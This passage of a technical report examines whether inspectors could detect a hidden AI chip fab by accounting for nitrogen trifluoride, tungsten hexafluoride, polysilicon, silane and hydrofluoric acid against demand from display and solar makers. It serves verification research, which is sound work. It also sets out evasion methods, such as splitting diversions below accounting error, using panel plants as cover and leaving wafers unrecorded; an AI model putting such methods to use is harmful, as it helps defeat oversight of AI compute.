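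The legitimate demand that provides cover can also shrink, as it did in Japan. According to Gas Review's *Mitsui Chemicals withdraws from NF3 business after production halt at Shimonoseki plant*, panels came to account for as much as half of Japanese NF3 demand after 2000. Total demand peaked at 1,600 tonnes a year in 2010–2011, then fell when panel production moved away. Central Glass stopped making NF3 in 2018, and Mitsui Chemicals followed in 2026. A state that had relied on panel makers for cover would have lost much of it within a few years, even with no change in its own chip industry.

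### How much China uses

The best available figures for Chinese nitrogen trifluoride demand come from *Current status and prospects of fluorinated electronic special gases* (Wu and Cui, 2025), a review by two engineers at Chinese chemical companies. Wu and Cui put Chinese demand at about 16,000 tonnes in 2021, or 40 to 42 per cent of the world total, which implies 38,000 to 40,000 tonnes worldwide. Their 2025 figure of 37,000 tonnes is a projection that assumes demand kept growing at its 2019–2021 rate of 23.2 per cent a year. At that rate, Chinese demand would exceed 100,000 tonnes in 2030.

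The projection may well be too high. Wu and Cui expected Chinese plants to produce only about 30,000 tonnes in 2025, so demand of 37,000 would require net imports of 7,000. That would be odd for a country that has, by their count, 46,300 tonnes of capacity and producers that export. The largest producer, PERIC Special Gases, supplies TSMC and the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix. It sold 10,579 tonnes of NF3 in 2025, up 13 per cent in a year, according to its annual report (派瑞特气, *2025年年度报告*, 2026). That growth is well short of the 23 per cent, though its rivals may have grown faster.

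Neither source divides the tonnage between chips, displays and solar cells. PERIC reports its revenue from chipmakers and panel makers as one figure. It names buyers of NF3 in both industries, including the chipmaker SMIC and the panel makers BOE, CSOT and LG Display, but withholds the name of its largest customer as a commercial secret. A third of its sales by value go through traders. Most of these are probably exports, but exports are too small to account for all of them, so traders must also have handled at least about a tenth of the sales inside China.

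The regional forecasts in SEMI's $18,000 gas report would be a poor independent check. For chips, its analysts combine forecasts of wafer starts with models of how each type of device is built, so the result would leave out a hidden fab's wafers.

The totals allow a rough estimate of the split. If SEMI's 7 per cent growth rate also held in earlier years, the world had capacity for about 83 million 300 mm wafers in 2021. Dividing 39,000 tonnes of NF3 among them gives 0.47 kg per wafer, even if no other industry used any. China's projected demand of 37,000 tonnes, divided among 2.4 million wafers a month, gives 1.3 kg. Chinese fabs are unlikely to use nearly three times as much per wafer as fabs elsewhere, so most of the difference probably goes to other buyers. At 0.47 kg per wafer, China's 300 mm fabs would use about 13,500 tonnes, leaving more than 60 per cent of the projected demand for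 panels, solar cells and smaller wafers. If total demand were only 30,000 tonnes, that share would still be 55 per cent. These figures mix years and treat capacity as use, but they make it likely that chips take the smaller part.

### What the reference fab would need

The 0.47 kg figure is a ceiling for the average wafer in 2021. Leading-edge logic could need more, because it has more layers and each deposition dirties a chamber. A litre of NF3 at ordinary pressure weighs about 3.2 grams, so a one-minute clean at three litres a minute uses roughly 10 grams. Fifty such cleans per wafer would use about half a kilogram. The flow, the time and the number of cleans are assumptions, and a fab could change all three.

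The table therefore covers 0.1 to 1 kg. It uses the projected Chinese demand of 37,000 tonnes and the earlier standard of a 95 per cent chance of detection with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| NF3 per wafer | Reference fab's yearly need | Share of Chinese demand | Error needed to catch it | Reference fabs hidden by a 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 6 tonnes | 0.016% | 0.005% | 410 |
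| 0.5 kg | 30 tonnes | 0.08% | 0.025% | 81 |
| 1 kg | 60 tonnes | 0.16% | 0.05% | 41 |

In the middle row, inspectors would need a national account accurate to one part in 4,000 if the total is 37,000 tonnes, or about one part in 3,300 if it is 30,000 tonnes. The unexplained 7,000-tonne difference between Wu and Cui's two figures for 2025 would supply the reference fab for more than two centuries.

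Displays provide less of this cover than their tonnage suggests, and a state's chipmakers alone would provide more than enough to hide one fab. If chip fabs were the only buyers, and used 13,500 tonnes, an account with a 2 per cent error would still fail to detect a diversion below about 890 tonnes, which is enough for thirty reference fabs. Including the other industries raises the number of fabs to eighty-one.

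Panel makers could still be a source of the gas itself. PERIC lists chip and panel customers under a single ultra-high-purity product, so a chip fab could probably use gas taken from a panel plant without needing a hidden purification plant. The gas would also be easy to move, since 30 tonnes a year is 2.5 tonnes a month, which fits on one lorry even with the weight of the cylinders.

Separate accounts for each plant would make diversion riskier. Suppose a panel plant buys 500 tonnes a year and inspectors can predict its needs to within 2 per cent, or 10 tonnes. The smallest detectable diversion would be 33 tonnes, and a state that took 30 tonnes from this plant alone would be close enough to that threshold to stand a good chance of being caught. If it took 6 tonnes from each of five such plants, each loss would be smaller than the 10-tonne error. Inspectors could predict a plant's gas use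 from the area of glass it coats, and check that area against sales of finished screens abroad. However, switching panel types could change gas use per square metre by more than 2 per cent.

### What one producer's figures leave open

As with wafers, the hidden fab might instead get its gas directly from a producer. PERIC's annual report shows roughly how closely an outsider can check a producer. The company made 11,055 tonnes of NF3 in 2025, sold 10,579 and added about 136 to its stock, which leaves about 340 tonnes unaccounted for in these figures. That is 3 per cent of production, and it would supply the reference fab for eleven years at 30 tonnes a year.

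There is an innocent explanation, at least for some of it. PERIC notes that it uses NF3 as a raw material for other products, and Wu and Cui describe a reaction between NF3 and tungsten powder as the main method of making tungsten hexafluoride (WF6), another chipmaking gas:

2 NF3 + W → WF6 + N2

Each tonne of WF6 takes at least 0.48 tonnes of NF3 by this method. PERIC made 1,308 tonnes of WF6, which would have required more than 620 tonnes of NF3, not 340. PERIC may have made some of the WF6 with elemental fluorine instead, or its production figure may leave out NF3 that it never purified for sale. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, though an inspector with access to the plant could presumably find out in a day.

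PERIC also had capacity for 18,500 tonnes at the end of the year, including 7,500 at a new site in Inner Mongolia. It could make the reference fab's 30 tonnes by raising its output by 0.3 per cent. Electricity use is a partly independent check, because PERIC makes NF3 by passing a current through a molten fluoride salt, and its largest supplier is the Hebei branch of the state power company. Power bills might reveal a whole undeclared gas plant, but they would not reveal an extra 0.3 per cent, since the yield of the process varies by more than that.

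A state could also avoid NF3. Wu and Cui list fluorine and carbonyl fluoride among its replacements in chamber cleaning, and expect environmental pressure to encourage the change. Fluorine is dangerous to handle, so suppliers usually dilute it with nitrogen. A fab that made its own fluorine would have to hide the electrolysis cells and their raw materials, but it would not appear in an accounting of NF3.

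### Checking the total from the air

NF3 is a powerful greenhouse gas that stays in the atmosphere for 740 years on average, according to Wu and Cui's table. Because so little of it breaks down, scientists can calculate global emissions from the yearly rise in its concentration. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere corresponds to about 12,600 tonnes of NF3.

Global emissions of nitrogen trifluoride were 1,930 tonnes in 2015 and 3,380 tonnes in 2021, according to measurements from eight stations. The standard deviation was about 600 tonnes in both years, or 18 per cent of the 2021 figure. Most uses of the gas are in electronics manufacture. Chip fabs also use carbon tetrafluoride, but its emissions are harder to interpret because, as Arnold and colleagues explain, they come mainly from aluminium smelters.

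Scientists need a model of the winds to find out which country the gas came from. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, by Arnold, Manning and colleagues, used measurements taken between 2008 and 2015 at Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju. Air reaches the island from China on some days and from Korea or Japan on others. In this kind of study, a weather model reconstructs the path the air took before each measurement, and researchers look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the measurements. *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*, by Weng, An and colleagues, also used air measurements to estimate China's emissions and their distribution across the country.

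Reported nitrogen trifluoride emissions don't always match atmospheric measurements. Liu and Prinn (2024), in *Increases in global and East Asian nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) emissions*, attribute a dominant share of global emissions to East Asia. They also found that the Japanese government had reported lower emissions than either atmospheric measurements or industrial data implied. Japan has no known reason to hide an AI chip fab, so the gap illustrates how far off an honest country's figures can be.

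Emissions are only a loose guide to use, because a fab destroys most of the NF3 it buys. If U is the amount used, p the share that passes through the plasma intact, q the share of this that survives the exhaust treatment, and L the losses from making and handling the gas, then emissions are

E = U × p × q + L

A plant that uses 1,000 tonnes, lets 5 per cent through and treats none of its exhaust emits 50 tonnes, ignoring L. If it lets only 2 per cent through, it can use 2,500 tonnes and emit the same amount. Global emissions in 2021 were about 9 per cent of Wu and Cui's estimate of global demand, but that average covers old and new equipment, treated and untreated exhaust, and leaks at gas plants. A factory that installs a better exhaust burner can cut its emissions sharply while buying more gas.

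Even if the 9 per cent were exact and constant, the 18 per cent error in emissions would carry over to the estimate of use. The smallest detectable diversion would then be 59 per cent of world demand, or about 23,000 tonnes. Atmospheric totals therefore cannot reveal a single fab, though they can reveal a badly wrong inventory.

Sampling close to a suspected site looks far more promising. If the reference fab used 30 tonnes a year and released 9 per cent of it, it would emit about 0.08 grams a second. For a release near the ground in a moderate wind, the standard plume formula gives a concentration of roughly 800 parts per trillion one kilometre downwind and 20 at ten kilometres, compared with a normal background of a few parts per trillion. This calculation is rough, but the plume would stand out at one kilometre even if better exhaust treatment removed another 95 per cent.

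Inspectors would need a rough idea of where to look and a way to take air samples there, with or without permission. Sampling would work best on a hidden fab far from any declared user of nitrogen trifluoride. A hidden line inside a declared fab would add very little to a plume that inspectors already expected. A neighbouring panel plant would also be good cover, because a plant that used 500 tonnes of the gas and released 9 per cent would emit seventeen times as much as the reference fab.

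### What panel makers don't buy

A panel maker has no ordinary reason to buy the machines that print leading-edge chips. The smallest feature that a projection system can print is approximately

R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process. Typical values for a panel machine are a wavelength of 365 nm, an aperture of about 0.1 and a k of 0.5, which give 1.8 micrometres. Makers of the sharpest screens can print somewhat finer, closer to one micrometre. An immersion scanner can print lines of about 0.04 micrometres in a single exposure.

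Panel makers could not adopt sharper lenses, which have larger apertures, because the depth over which an image stays in focus shrinks roughly with the square of the aperture. This depth is a few tens of micrometres for the panel machine and a fraction of a micrometre for the immersion scanner. A sheet of glass three metres wide is not flat enough for the immersion scanner, so a declared panel plant that ordered one would need to explain why.

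Chip fabs use WF6 to deposit tungsten in the tiny vertical holes that connect one layer to another. Two lists suggest that panel makers buy little or none of it. PERIC lists only chipmakers as WF6 customers, although its list of NF3 customers includes several panel makers. The Linx analysts' list of gas uses in display manufacturing covers silicon films, doping, oxidation and nitridation, chamber cleaning and etching, but not metal deposition. Neither list is exhaustive. WF6 also has small uses outside electronics, such as coating steel and making X-ray electrodes.

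WF6 has hardly any buyers outside chipmaking, so one might expect a diversion to stand out. TrendForce (2026), a market-research firm, relays an estimate that the world produces 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, a fraction of the figure for NF3. Wu and Cui projected that Chinese demand would reach 4,500 tonnes in 2025, again by extrapolating rapid growth, here 42 per cent a year from 1,100 tonnes in 2021. PERIC's sales of WF6 rose by only 3 per cent in 2025, so actual demand could be much lower.

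But the reference fab also needs less of the gas. World demand divided by world 300 mm capacity is about 0.08 kg per wafer, or 5 tonnes a year for the reference fab. Logic may need less than this average, because much of the growth in demand comes from flash memory, which stacks its cells in more than a hundred layers. To detect 5 tonnes in 4,500, inspectors would need an account accurate to 0.034 per cent, which is hardly easier than the 0.025 per cent for NF3. Even if Chinese demand were only 2,000 tonnes, the account would have to be accurate to 0.08 per cent. Removing display makers from the background demand doesn't help much, because makers of memory and mature-node chips still buy the same gas.

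The small number of producers is more useful to a verifier. In June 2026, TrendForce relayed reports that two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, would permanently stop making WF6 in July. Together they supplied 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes, about a quarter of the world total, mostly at purities of 99.9999% or higher. WF6 producers also depend on NF3 supplies. TrendForce had earlier reported that an accident at Kanto Denka's NF3 plant raised fears of a WF6 shortage.

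Because so few factories make WF6, inspectors could try to account for it there rather than at every fab that buys it. In China they would have to start with PERIC, which has the world's largest capacity, 2,000 tonnes a year, and ran at about two-thirds of that in 2025. PERIC's published WF6 figures don't balance either, since they show it selling more than it made while its stock rose. The discrepancy is about 39 tonnes, perhaps because PERIC bought some gas for resale. The reference fab would need an eighth of that amount in a year.

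## Solar cells, polysilicon and silane

Solar manufacturers buy far more purified silicon than chipmakers do. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), a US trade body, cites a forecast that solar makers would need 1,379,400 tonnes that year and chipmakers 33,500 tonnes. Solar demand could therefore hide a fab's silicon purchases many times over, unless the higher purity that chips require reveals the diversion.

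### Where the two routes part

Both industries start from silica, the main constituent of sand. A furnace heats it with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves metallurgical-grade silicon, about 98 per cent pure. A chemical plant then reacts this with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C:

Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl3 + H2

Distillation separates the trichlorosilane from compounds that boil at other temperatures. The plant mixes the purified vapour with hydrogen and passes it over rods heated to about 1,100 °C, where the reaction reverses and deposits silicon on them. Workers break the rods into chunks of polysilicon, named for its many small crystals.

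*Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study commissioned by the German producer Wacker, compares how solar-grade and chip-grade polysilicon are made. Chip-grade producers distil five times instead of three, grow the rods in smaller reactors at about 1 mm an hour instead of 1.9, and etch more of the surface away afterwards. The equipment is otherwise much the same.

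Both industries pull a single-crystal ingot from melted polysilicon. Solar makers can tolerate defects that would ruin a processor, so they pull the ingot faster. They then cut it into wafers about 0.13 mm thick. A 300 mm chip wafer is 0.775 mm thick, and its supplier grinds the edge, polishes both faces and inspects the surface. For logic chips, the supplier usually adds an epitaxial layer, a film of new silicon that continues the crystal underneath. A chip fab can't use solar wafers, so anyone diverting silicon to one would have to do it before slicing, most conveniently as polysilicon.

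### Eighteen tonnes a year

A finished 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, but making one takes more silicon. The saw turns part of the ingot to dust, and the supplier loses more in grinding, in the cropped ends and in the residue left in the crucible. If each wafer uses up 1.1 mm of ingot, sawing and thinning alone raise the requirement to about 180 grams.

World totals suggest a higher figure. SEMI's capacity forecasts imply about 109 million 300 mm wafers in 2025, and dividing SIA's 33,500 tonnes among them gives 0.31 kg each. Including the silicon used for smaller wafers inflates this figure, while assuming that fabs run at full capacity lowers it. At 0.3 kg per wafer, the reference fab needs 18 tonnes of polysilicon a year. A beginner whose waste doubled that amount would need 36 tonnes.

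In an anti-dumping review, China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), put Chinese demand for solar-grade polysilicon at 1,836,998 tonnes in 2024, or 95.7 per cent of the world total. The table applies the earlier detection standard to this background and to smaller ones. The last row assumes that China's 300 mm fabs run at full capacity and that Chinese suppliers grow all the wafers those fabs use, which they don't yet do.

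| Background | Tonnes a year | Error needed to catch 18 tonnes | Reference fabs hidden by a 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar grade, China, 2024 | 1,840,000 | 0.0003% | 6,700 |
| Solar grade, world, 2025 | 1,380,000 | 0.0004% | 5,000 |
| Chip grade, world, 2025 | 33,500 | 0.016% | 120 |
| Chip grade, China, if self-sufficient | 8,600 | 0.06% | 32 |

The row for the world's chip-grade polysilicon needs the same accuracy as the one for the world's 300 mm wafers, because it counts nearly the same silicon, in tonnes. If Chinese suppliers grew only a third of the country's wafers, the figure in the last row would fall to about ten fabs.

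The ministry's review also shows roughly how large the errors in a real account can be. The ministry collected figures for output, domestic sales and year-end stocks from a dozen Chinese producers, which made more than half of the country's solar polysilicon. Output minus domestic sales and additions to stock should equal exports plus the firms' own use.

| Year | Output (tonnes) | Domestic sales | Change in stock | Remainder | Remainder as share of output |
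|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 321,693 | 328,952 | +14,365 | −21,624 | −6.7% |
| 2022 | 585,744 | 592,226 | +29,349 | −35,831 | −6.1% |
| 2023 | 875,365 | 909,534 | −34,408 | +239 | +0.03% |
| 2024 | 1,034,874 | 916,550 | +113,171 | +5,153 | +0.5% |

Exports can't explain the negative remainders. Perhaps some producers resold silicon bought from others, or sold it to each other, so that the same tonne was counted twice. The four percentages have a standard deviation of about 4 per cent, which is within the range assumed earlier for u. As far as anyone knows, the firms had no fab to hide. Investigators visited two of the firms over two days. Although the remainder for 2024 is small, it would supply the reference fab for 286 years.

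Stocks and idle plants make the account even less accurate. World polysilicon stocks reached a record 400,000 tonnes at the end of 2024, according to the White House's tariff proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026). TaiyangNews, a solar trade publication, reports that Chinese producers ran at only 38.6 per cent of capacity in the first half of 2025 and cut output by 44 per cent from a year earlier. Some of these plants will probably close, and Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025) warns that closing too much capacity could cause a shortage by 2028. But even if solar demand fell to a tenth of its 2024 level, a 2 per cent error in the account would still be large enough to hide the consumption of several hundred reference fabs.

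### Whether purity restores the signal

According to SIA, chips require silicon that is at least eleven nines pure, meaning at most ten parts per trillion of impurity, while solar cells require six to ten nines. Solar silicon therefore contains about 10 to 100,000 times as much impurity as silicon that just meets the chip requirement.

Brailovsky and colleagues give more useful limits, taken from a Chinese standard for the electronic grades and from their institute's own data for solar. The table converts them to parts per trillion, by number of atoms for the dopants and by weight for the metals. The dopants are impurities that change how silicon conducts, and they include donors, such as phosphorus, and acceptors, such as boron.

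| Impurity limit | Special electronic | Electronic 1 | Electronic 2 | Electronic 3 | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 30 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Acceptors | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Metals in the bulk | 100 | 300 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Metals on the surface | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The special grade allows 40 parts per trillion of dopants alone, four times the total impurities that eleven-nines purity would permit. The count of nines is evidently a loose description, so inspectors would need measurements of the impurities. The gap between solar and chip silicon also depends on the impurity. The solar limit for metals is stricter than that of the lowest electronic grade, but the limit for donors is 17 times looser than that of the lowest electronic grade and 167 times looser than that of the highest.

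Much solar silicon is purer than these limits require. Most new solar cells use n-type wafers, which need purer silicon than older designs did, so producers have had a commercial reason to improve. There seems to be no public survey of how much of their output meets any of the electronic limits, but the state would not need much. If one batch in a thousand qualified, China's solar industry would have handled about 1,800 tonnes of suitable silicon in 2024, enough for a hundred reference fabs. Producers already test samples from their production runs, so the state could pick out the best batches without building anything.

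A solar polysilicon plant could also make chip-grade silicon on purpose. A small reactor growing twelve pairs of rods, each rod two metres tall and 150 mm thick, would yield about two tonnes per run. Nine runs would supply the reference fab for a year and, at a week per run, would take about two months. Brailovsky and colleagues estimate that chip-grade silicon takes 32 to 53 kWh more electricity per kilogram than solar grade. For 18 tonnes, that is at most about 1 GWh. A solar plant making 100,000 tonnes a year uses roughly 6,000 GWh, so its electricity use would not reveal the switch.

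Pulling the crystal purifies the silicon further. As the melt freezes, most impurities prefer to stay in the liquid, and SIA notes that growers later discard them in the residue. If C0 is the concentration in the melt at the start and g is the fraction that has frozen, the concentration entering the crystal is

C = k × C0 × (1 − g)^(k − 1)

where k measures how readily the crystal takes up the impurity. For iron, k is about 0.00001, so the crystal is almost free of it if the furnace itself is clean. Phosphorus has a k of 0.35 and boron 0.8, so the crystal keeps much of both.

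Even silicon at the solar-grade limit for donors may be tolerable. Makers of ordinary logic wafers typically add about 1.3 × 10^15 boron atoms per cubic centimetre. Silicon at the solar limit contains 2.5 × 10^14 donor atoms per cubic centimetre, and if these were all phosphorus, about 9 × 10^13 would enter the first part of the crystal. They would cancel about 7 per cent of the added boron there, rising to 19 per cent once four-fifths of the melt had frozen. A grower could adjust the boron or discard the last part of the crystal. The transistors would also sit in the epitaxial layer, which is made from purified gas, not the polysilicon. Carbon and crystal defects could still reduce the yield, and no published test seems to show a 7 nm chip made from solar-grade silicon, so this is only an argument that it might work.

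The strongest objection is that China could not until recently make chip-grade silicon in quantity. SIA wrote in August 2025 that Chinese producers lacked the equipment and know-how to do so at scale. It also attributed about three-quarters of the world's chip-grade supply to two foreign companies, Wacker and the US firm Hemlock, so a state that relied on imports would at least leave records abroad. But SIA's own capacity figures are hard to square with its claim about Chinese producers. They give China 94.7 per cent of world polysilicon capacity, of which 98 per cent is for solar grade. The other 2 per cent, out of roughly 3 million tonnes, would be 60,000 tonnes. That is nearly double the polysilicon that the world's chipmakers need, so most of it presumably isn't chip-grade in any practical sense.

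China now has at least one established supplier of electronic-grade polysilicon. GMT8 Press (2026) reports that Jiangsu Xinhua Semiconductor, which applied in February 2026 to list on the Shanghai exchange, sells it to several Chinese wafer makers for 300 mm wafers. It is unclear how much goes into wafers for advanced chips, but the reference fab would need only 18 tonnes.

Requiring plants that make chip-grade polysilicon to make nothing else would simplify the inspectors' accounts, but producers would resist it. According to the White House proclamation, they depend on large volumes of solar silicon to keep their unit costs down. Bernreuter estimates reproduced by Brailovsky and colleagues show that chip-grade polysilicon made up about 40 per cent of Hemlock's output and 20 per cent of Wacker's in 2024.

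### The finished wafer is harder to get

Turning 18 tonnes of good polysilicon into 60,000 usable wafers is a more serious obstacle than obtaining the polysilicon. According to SIA, a typical 300 mm ingot is 7 feet long and weighs 600 pounds (272 kg). At that weight, the reference fab needs at most 66 ingots a year. If each takes four or five days to melt, grow and cool, a single furnace could nearly produce them all. Many solar growers already pull ingots close to 300 mm across, because the largest solar wafers, which are 210 mm square, require that width.

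The hard part of making these wafers is achieving the required quality. The grower must keep the pulling speed and the temperature gradient closely balanced to avoid clusters of missing or surplus atoms, often using a magnet around the furnace to calm the melt. The polished surface must then be flat to within tens of nanometres across the area that a scanner exposes at once. According to SIA, wafer production takes years to perfect and uses much of the same specialized equipment as chip fabs. Six companies hold 92 per cent of the world market.

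Chinese companies have lost heavily in entering this market. The accounting firm Lixin (2026) gives the results of its client National Silicon Industry Group, one of China's main wafer makers, in a reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange. Revenue rose from 3.39 billion yuan in 2024 to 3.72 billion in 2025, but the gross margin fell from −9 to −17 per cent, which means that the company sold its wafers for less than they cost to make. These figures cover every wafer size and do not establish whether the cause was low prices, poor yields or new plants running below capacity. A government that wanted a hidden supply would not care much about losses. It would more likely take wafers from an existing maker, which could easily record them as scrap, than build a secret one.

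Unlike polysilicon, wafers can be identified individually, which helps inspectors. According to SIA, the supplier engraves a unique identifier on each wafer with a laser and shares thousands of measurements per wafer with the customer. The supplier also needs the fab's specification before it grows the crystal, since diameter, orientation and resistivity depend on it. Inspectors could therefore check lists of individual wafers instead of estimating a remainder in a national total. If supplier and fab both had to report every identifier, a missing crate of 500 wafers would show up as 500 mismatches between their lists.

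A state that controlled the supplier could leave some wafers unmarked or out of the records. It would then have to account for the ingots they came from, and an inspector who weighed ingots and counted slices could notice missing silicon. Weighing ingots is worthwhile because the reference fab would take only five or six a month. Its polysilicon would be harder to track, since a sack of it would look like any other in a warehouse full of solar feedstock.

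### Silane

Silane has a smaller market than polysilicon, but solar makers dominate much of it too. They use silane to deposit the silicon nitride coating and, in some cell designs, a thin layer of silicon. The trade magazine gasworld also describes thin-film panels, in which silicon deposited from silane replaces the wafer. The magazine's estimate of world silane demand, 3,500 to 4,000 tonnes a year, is evidently old.

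A rough calculation gives a minimum for present silane use. *Ge Honglin* (2025), from the metals-market news service SMM, puts China's 2024 solar wafer output at 718 GW, which is 3 billion square metres at 240 watts per square metre. Coating both faces with 75 nanometres of silicon nitride takes at least 900 tonnes of silane, and adding a 100-nanometre silicon layer to one face takes 800 more. Actual use would be higher because part of the gas leaves the chamber unreacted, though not every cell has the silicon layer.

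The reference fab might deposit the equivalent of five micrometres of silicon per wafer. In theory this takes about one gram of silane, but the fab would perhaps use 10 to 100 grams because some silicon coats the chamber walls and some gas leaves unreacted. The fab would then need 0.6 to 6 tonnes of silane a year. Even with a background of only 1,700 tonnes and an error of 2 per cent, the smallest detectable diversion is 112 tonnes, about nineteen times the upper estimate of the fab's yearly need.

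Another solar use is much larger. Some producers make polysilicon by decomposing silane onto small silicon beads in a fluidized bed, a chamber where rising gas keeps the beads in motion. Bernreuter estimates, according to Brailovsky and colleagues, that fluidized beds' share of solar polysilicon rose from 2 per cent in 2020 to 15 per cent in 2024. Fifteen per cent of Chinese demand is about 276,000 tonnes, and if all of it was made from silane, the plants consumed roughly 300,000 tonnes of the gas. They generally make it on site, so most market statistics leave it out. One such plant could supply the reference fab's yearly requirement, which is less than the plants' combined national consumption in an hour.

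Silane grade would be a modest barrier to diversion. Impurities in the silane end up in the polysilicon beads, so the producer already has to purify it well, although a fab would want tighter impurity limits and cleaner cylinders. SEMI's list of chipmaking gases also includes trichlorosilane, dichlorosilane and silicon tetrachloride, all of which polysilicon plants make or recover in bulk.

Estimates of silane sales are too inconsistent to show how much is sold. On the same website, MarketPublishers' *Global Silane Gas Market Growth 2025-2031* values the 2025 market at $412 million, while MarketPublishers' *Global Silane(SiH4) Gas Market Growth 2025-2031* values it at $1,086 million. New buyers will add to the confusion. Fastmarkets' *Silicon anodes could boost EV affordability* describes a battery company that wants silane for silicon anodes and worries about competing with solar manufacturers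 for it.

### Customs headings that mix the industries

Customs data are of limited use for measuring background demand for silicon. Nearly every country classifies its trade under the same six-digit Harmonized System codes, but these codes group silicon by its form and take little account of who will use it.

| Heading | What it covers | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| 2804.61 | Silicon at least 99.99% pure | Solar-grade and chip-grade polysilicon |
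| 3818.00 | Elements doped for electronics, as discs or wafers; doped compounds | Solar wafers and chip wafers |
| 8486.10 | Machines for making semiconductor ingots or wafers | Solar and chip crystal pullers, saws and polishers |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making semiconductor devices or integrated circuits | Solar-cell lines and chip-fab machines, including scanners |
| 8541.42, 8541.43 | Solar cells; solar modules | Solar only |
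| 8542 | Integrated circuits | Chips only |

White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* confirms that the US version of heading 2804.61 includes both grades. The purity threshold is four nines (99.99%), so silicon at the threshold may contain ten million times as much impurity as eleven-nines silicon. The finished products have separate headings, but their inputs and the machines that make them do not. Goods are therefore harder to tell apart by heading for solar cells than for displays, because machines for making display panels have their own heading, 8486.30.

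An inspector could try to find the chip part of a mixed heading by subtracting estimated solar use. If chips account for a share s of the total, and the estimate of solar use has a relative error e, the relative error in the chip part is

e × (1 − s) / s

For polysilicon, s is 0.024, so the multiplier is about 41, and a 1 per cent error in solar use becomes a 41 per cent error in chip use. Estimates of solar use differ by much more than that. SunSirs (2026), a commodity-price service, put world solar demand for 2025 at 1,143,500 tonnes. That is about 236,000 tonnes less than the forecast SIA cites, a difference seven times the size of the entire chip market for polysilicon.

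The mixed heading may already have distorted official figures. In the Chinese ministry's review, US exports of solar-grade polysilicon in 2021 were 50,319 tonnes, while US output was 42,000 tonnes. The difference could have come from sales from stock or from chip-grade exports recorded under the same heading.

Prices would help to distinguish solar goods from chip goods. SIA values yearly wafer purchases at $13.5 billion, or about $400 for each kilogram of polysilicon used to make them, while the Chinese producers in the ministry's review sold solar polysilicon for under $6 a kilogram in 2024. From December 2026, US importers that want to avoid the full minimum-price tariff will have to document the price of their first sale. The minimum for polysilicon is $21 a kilogram for either grade. Countries can also add their own digits to tariff codes, as China does for some lithography machines.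 An agreement could require every party to do this for solar and chip goods, but that would improve only the records of cross-border trade. China makes most of the world's polysilicon and turns it into wafers at home, so the 18 tonnes would not have to pass through customs.

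## Hydrogen fluoride and Japan's 2019 export controls

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three materials that South Korean firms bought to make chips and displays. One was hydrogen fluoride (HF), and Japanese politicians claimed that some of it had gone missing in Korea. The dispute lasted until 2023 and made public an unusual amount of information about suspected diversion. It also tested how quickly a country can replace a very pure chemical when its usual supplier stops delivering.

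### What the acid does, and how much a fab needs

Pure HF boils at about 20 °C. Fabs mostly buy it as hydrofluoric acid, a solution in water at about 50 per cent strength, and dilute it further. The acid dissolves silicon oxide but hardly attacks silicon:

SiO2 + 6 HF → H2SiF6 + 2 H2O

Chip fabs use hydrogen fluoride to strip oxide films and to remove the thin oxide that grows on bare silicon in air. Display makers use it for cleaning and for thinning glass. Solar cell makers use it to remove the glassy layer that doping leaves on a cell.

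The reaction needs very little HF. Dissolving a full micrometre of oxide from a 300 mm wafer takes about 0.3 grams. Fabs buy far more than that because they replace their baths before impurities build up. An inspector could not predict a fab's consumption from the chemistry, because it depends mainly on how often the fab changes its baths.

Trade figures in *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls to the Republic of Korea* (2019) allow a rough estimate of how much HF a fab uses per wafer. The paper is a defence of Japan's measures by the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a non-governmental Japanese body. Korea shipped 4,050 tonnes of HF to China in 2018, all of it to the two provinces where Korean chipmakers have plants. If those plants together started about 240,000 wafers a month, which is an assumption, the shipments come to 1.4 kg of acid per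 wafer. The plants may also have bought acid from other suppliers. The table covers a range around this figure and compares the reference fab's use with the 36,800 tonnes that Japan exported to Korea in 2018. It assumes that customs weighed the acid together with its water.

| Acid per wafer | Reference fab's yearly need | Share of Japan's exports to Korea | Error needed to catch it | Reference fabs hidden by a 2% error |
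|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 30 tonnes | 0.08% | 0.025% | 81 |
| 1.5 kg | 90 tonnes | 0.24% | 0.07% | 27 |
| 5 kg | 300 tonnes | 0.8% | 0.25% | 8 |

If 300 mm fabs were China's only buyers of electronic-grade acid, and all of them used the same amount per wafer, the reference fab's share of Chinese demand would equal its share of wafer starts, 0.2 per cent. At 1.5 kg per wafer, total Chinese demand would be about 43,000 tonnes a year. Other buyers reduce the fab's share. China made about 3 billion square metres of solar wafers in 2024, so every 10 grams of acid per square metre would add 30,000 tonnes to annual demand, though solar plants can use a lower grade.

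Electronics is a small part of the HF market. Chemical companies make HF from the mineral fluorspar and use most of it for refrigerants, plastics such as Teflon, and the aluminium fluoride that smelters need. Oil refineries, steelworks and uranium plants also buy it. The world mines about nine million tonnes of fluorspar a year. If half to two-thirds of that becomes HF, HF output is between two and three million tonnes.

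### From the first licences to the end of the dispute

On 1 July 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that from 4 July exporters would need individual licences to ship hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide (a heat-resistant plastic) to Korea. Exporters had previously used bulk licences, which cover many shipments for up to three years. METI also began removing Korea from its "white countries", the list of states that receive the lightest export checks.

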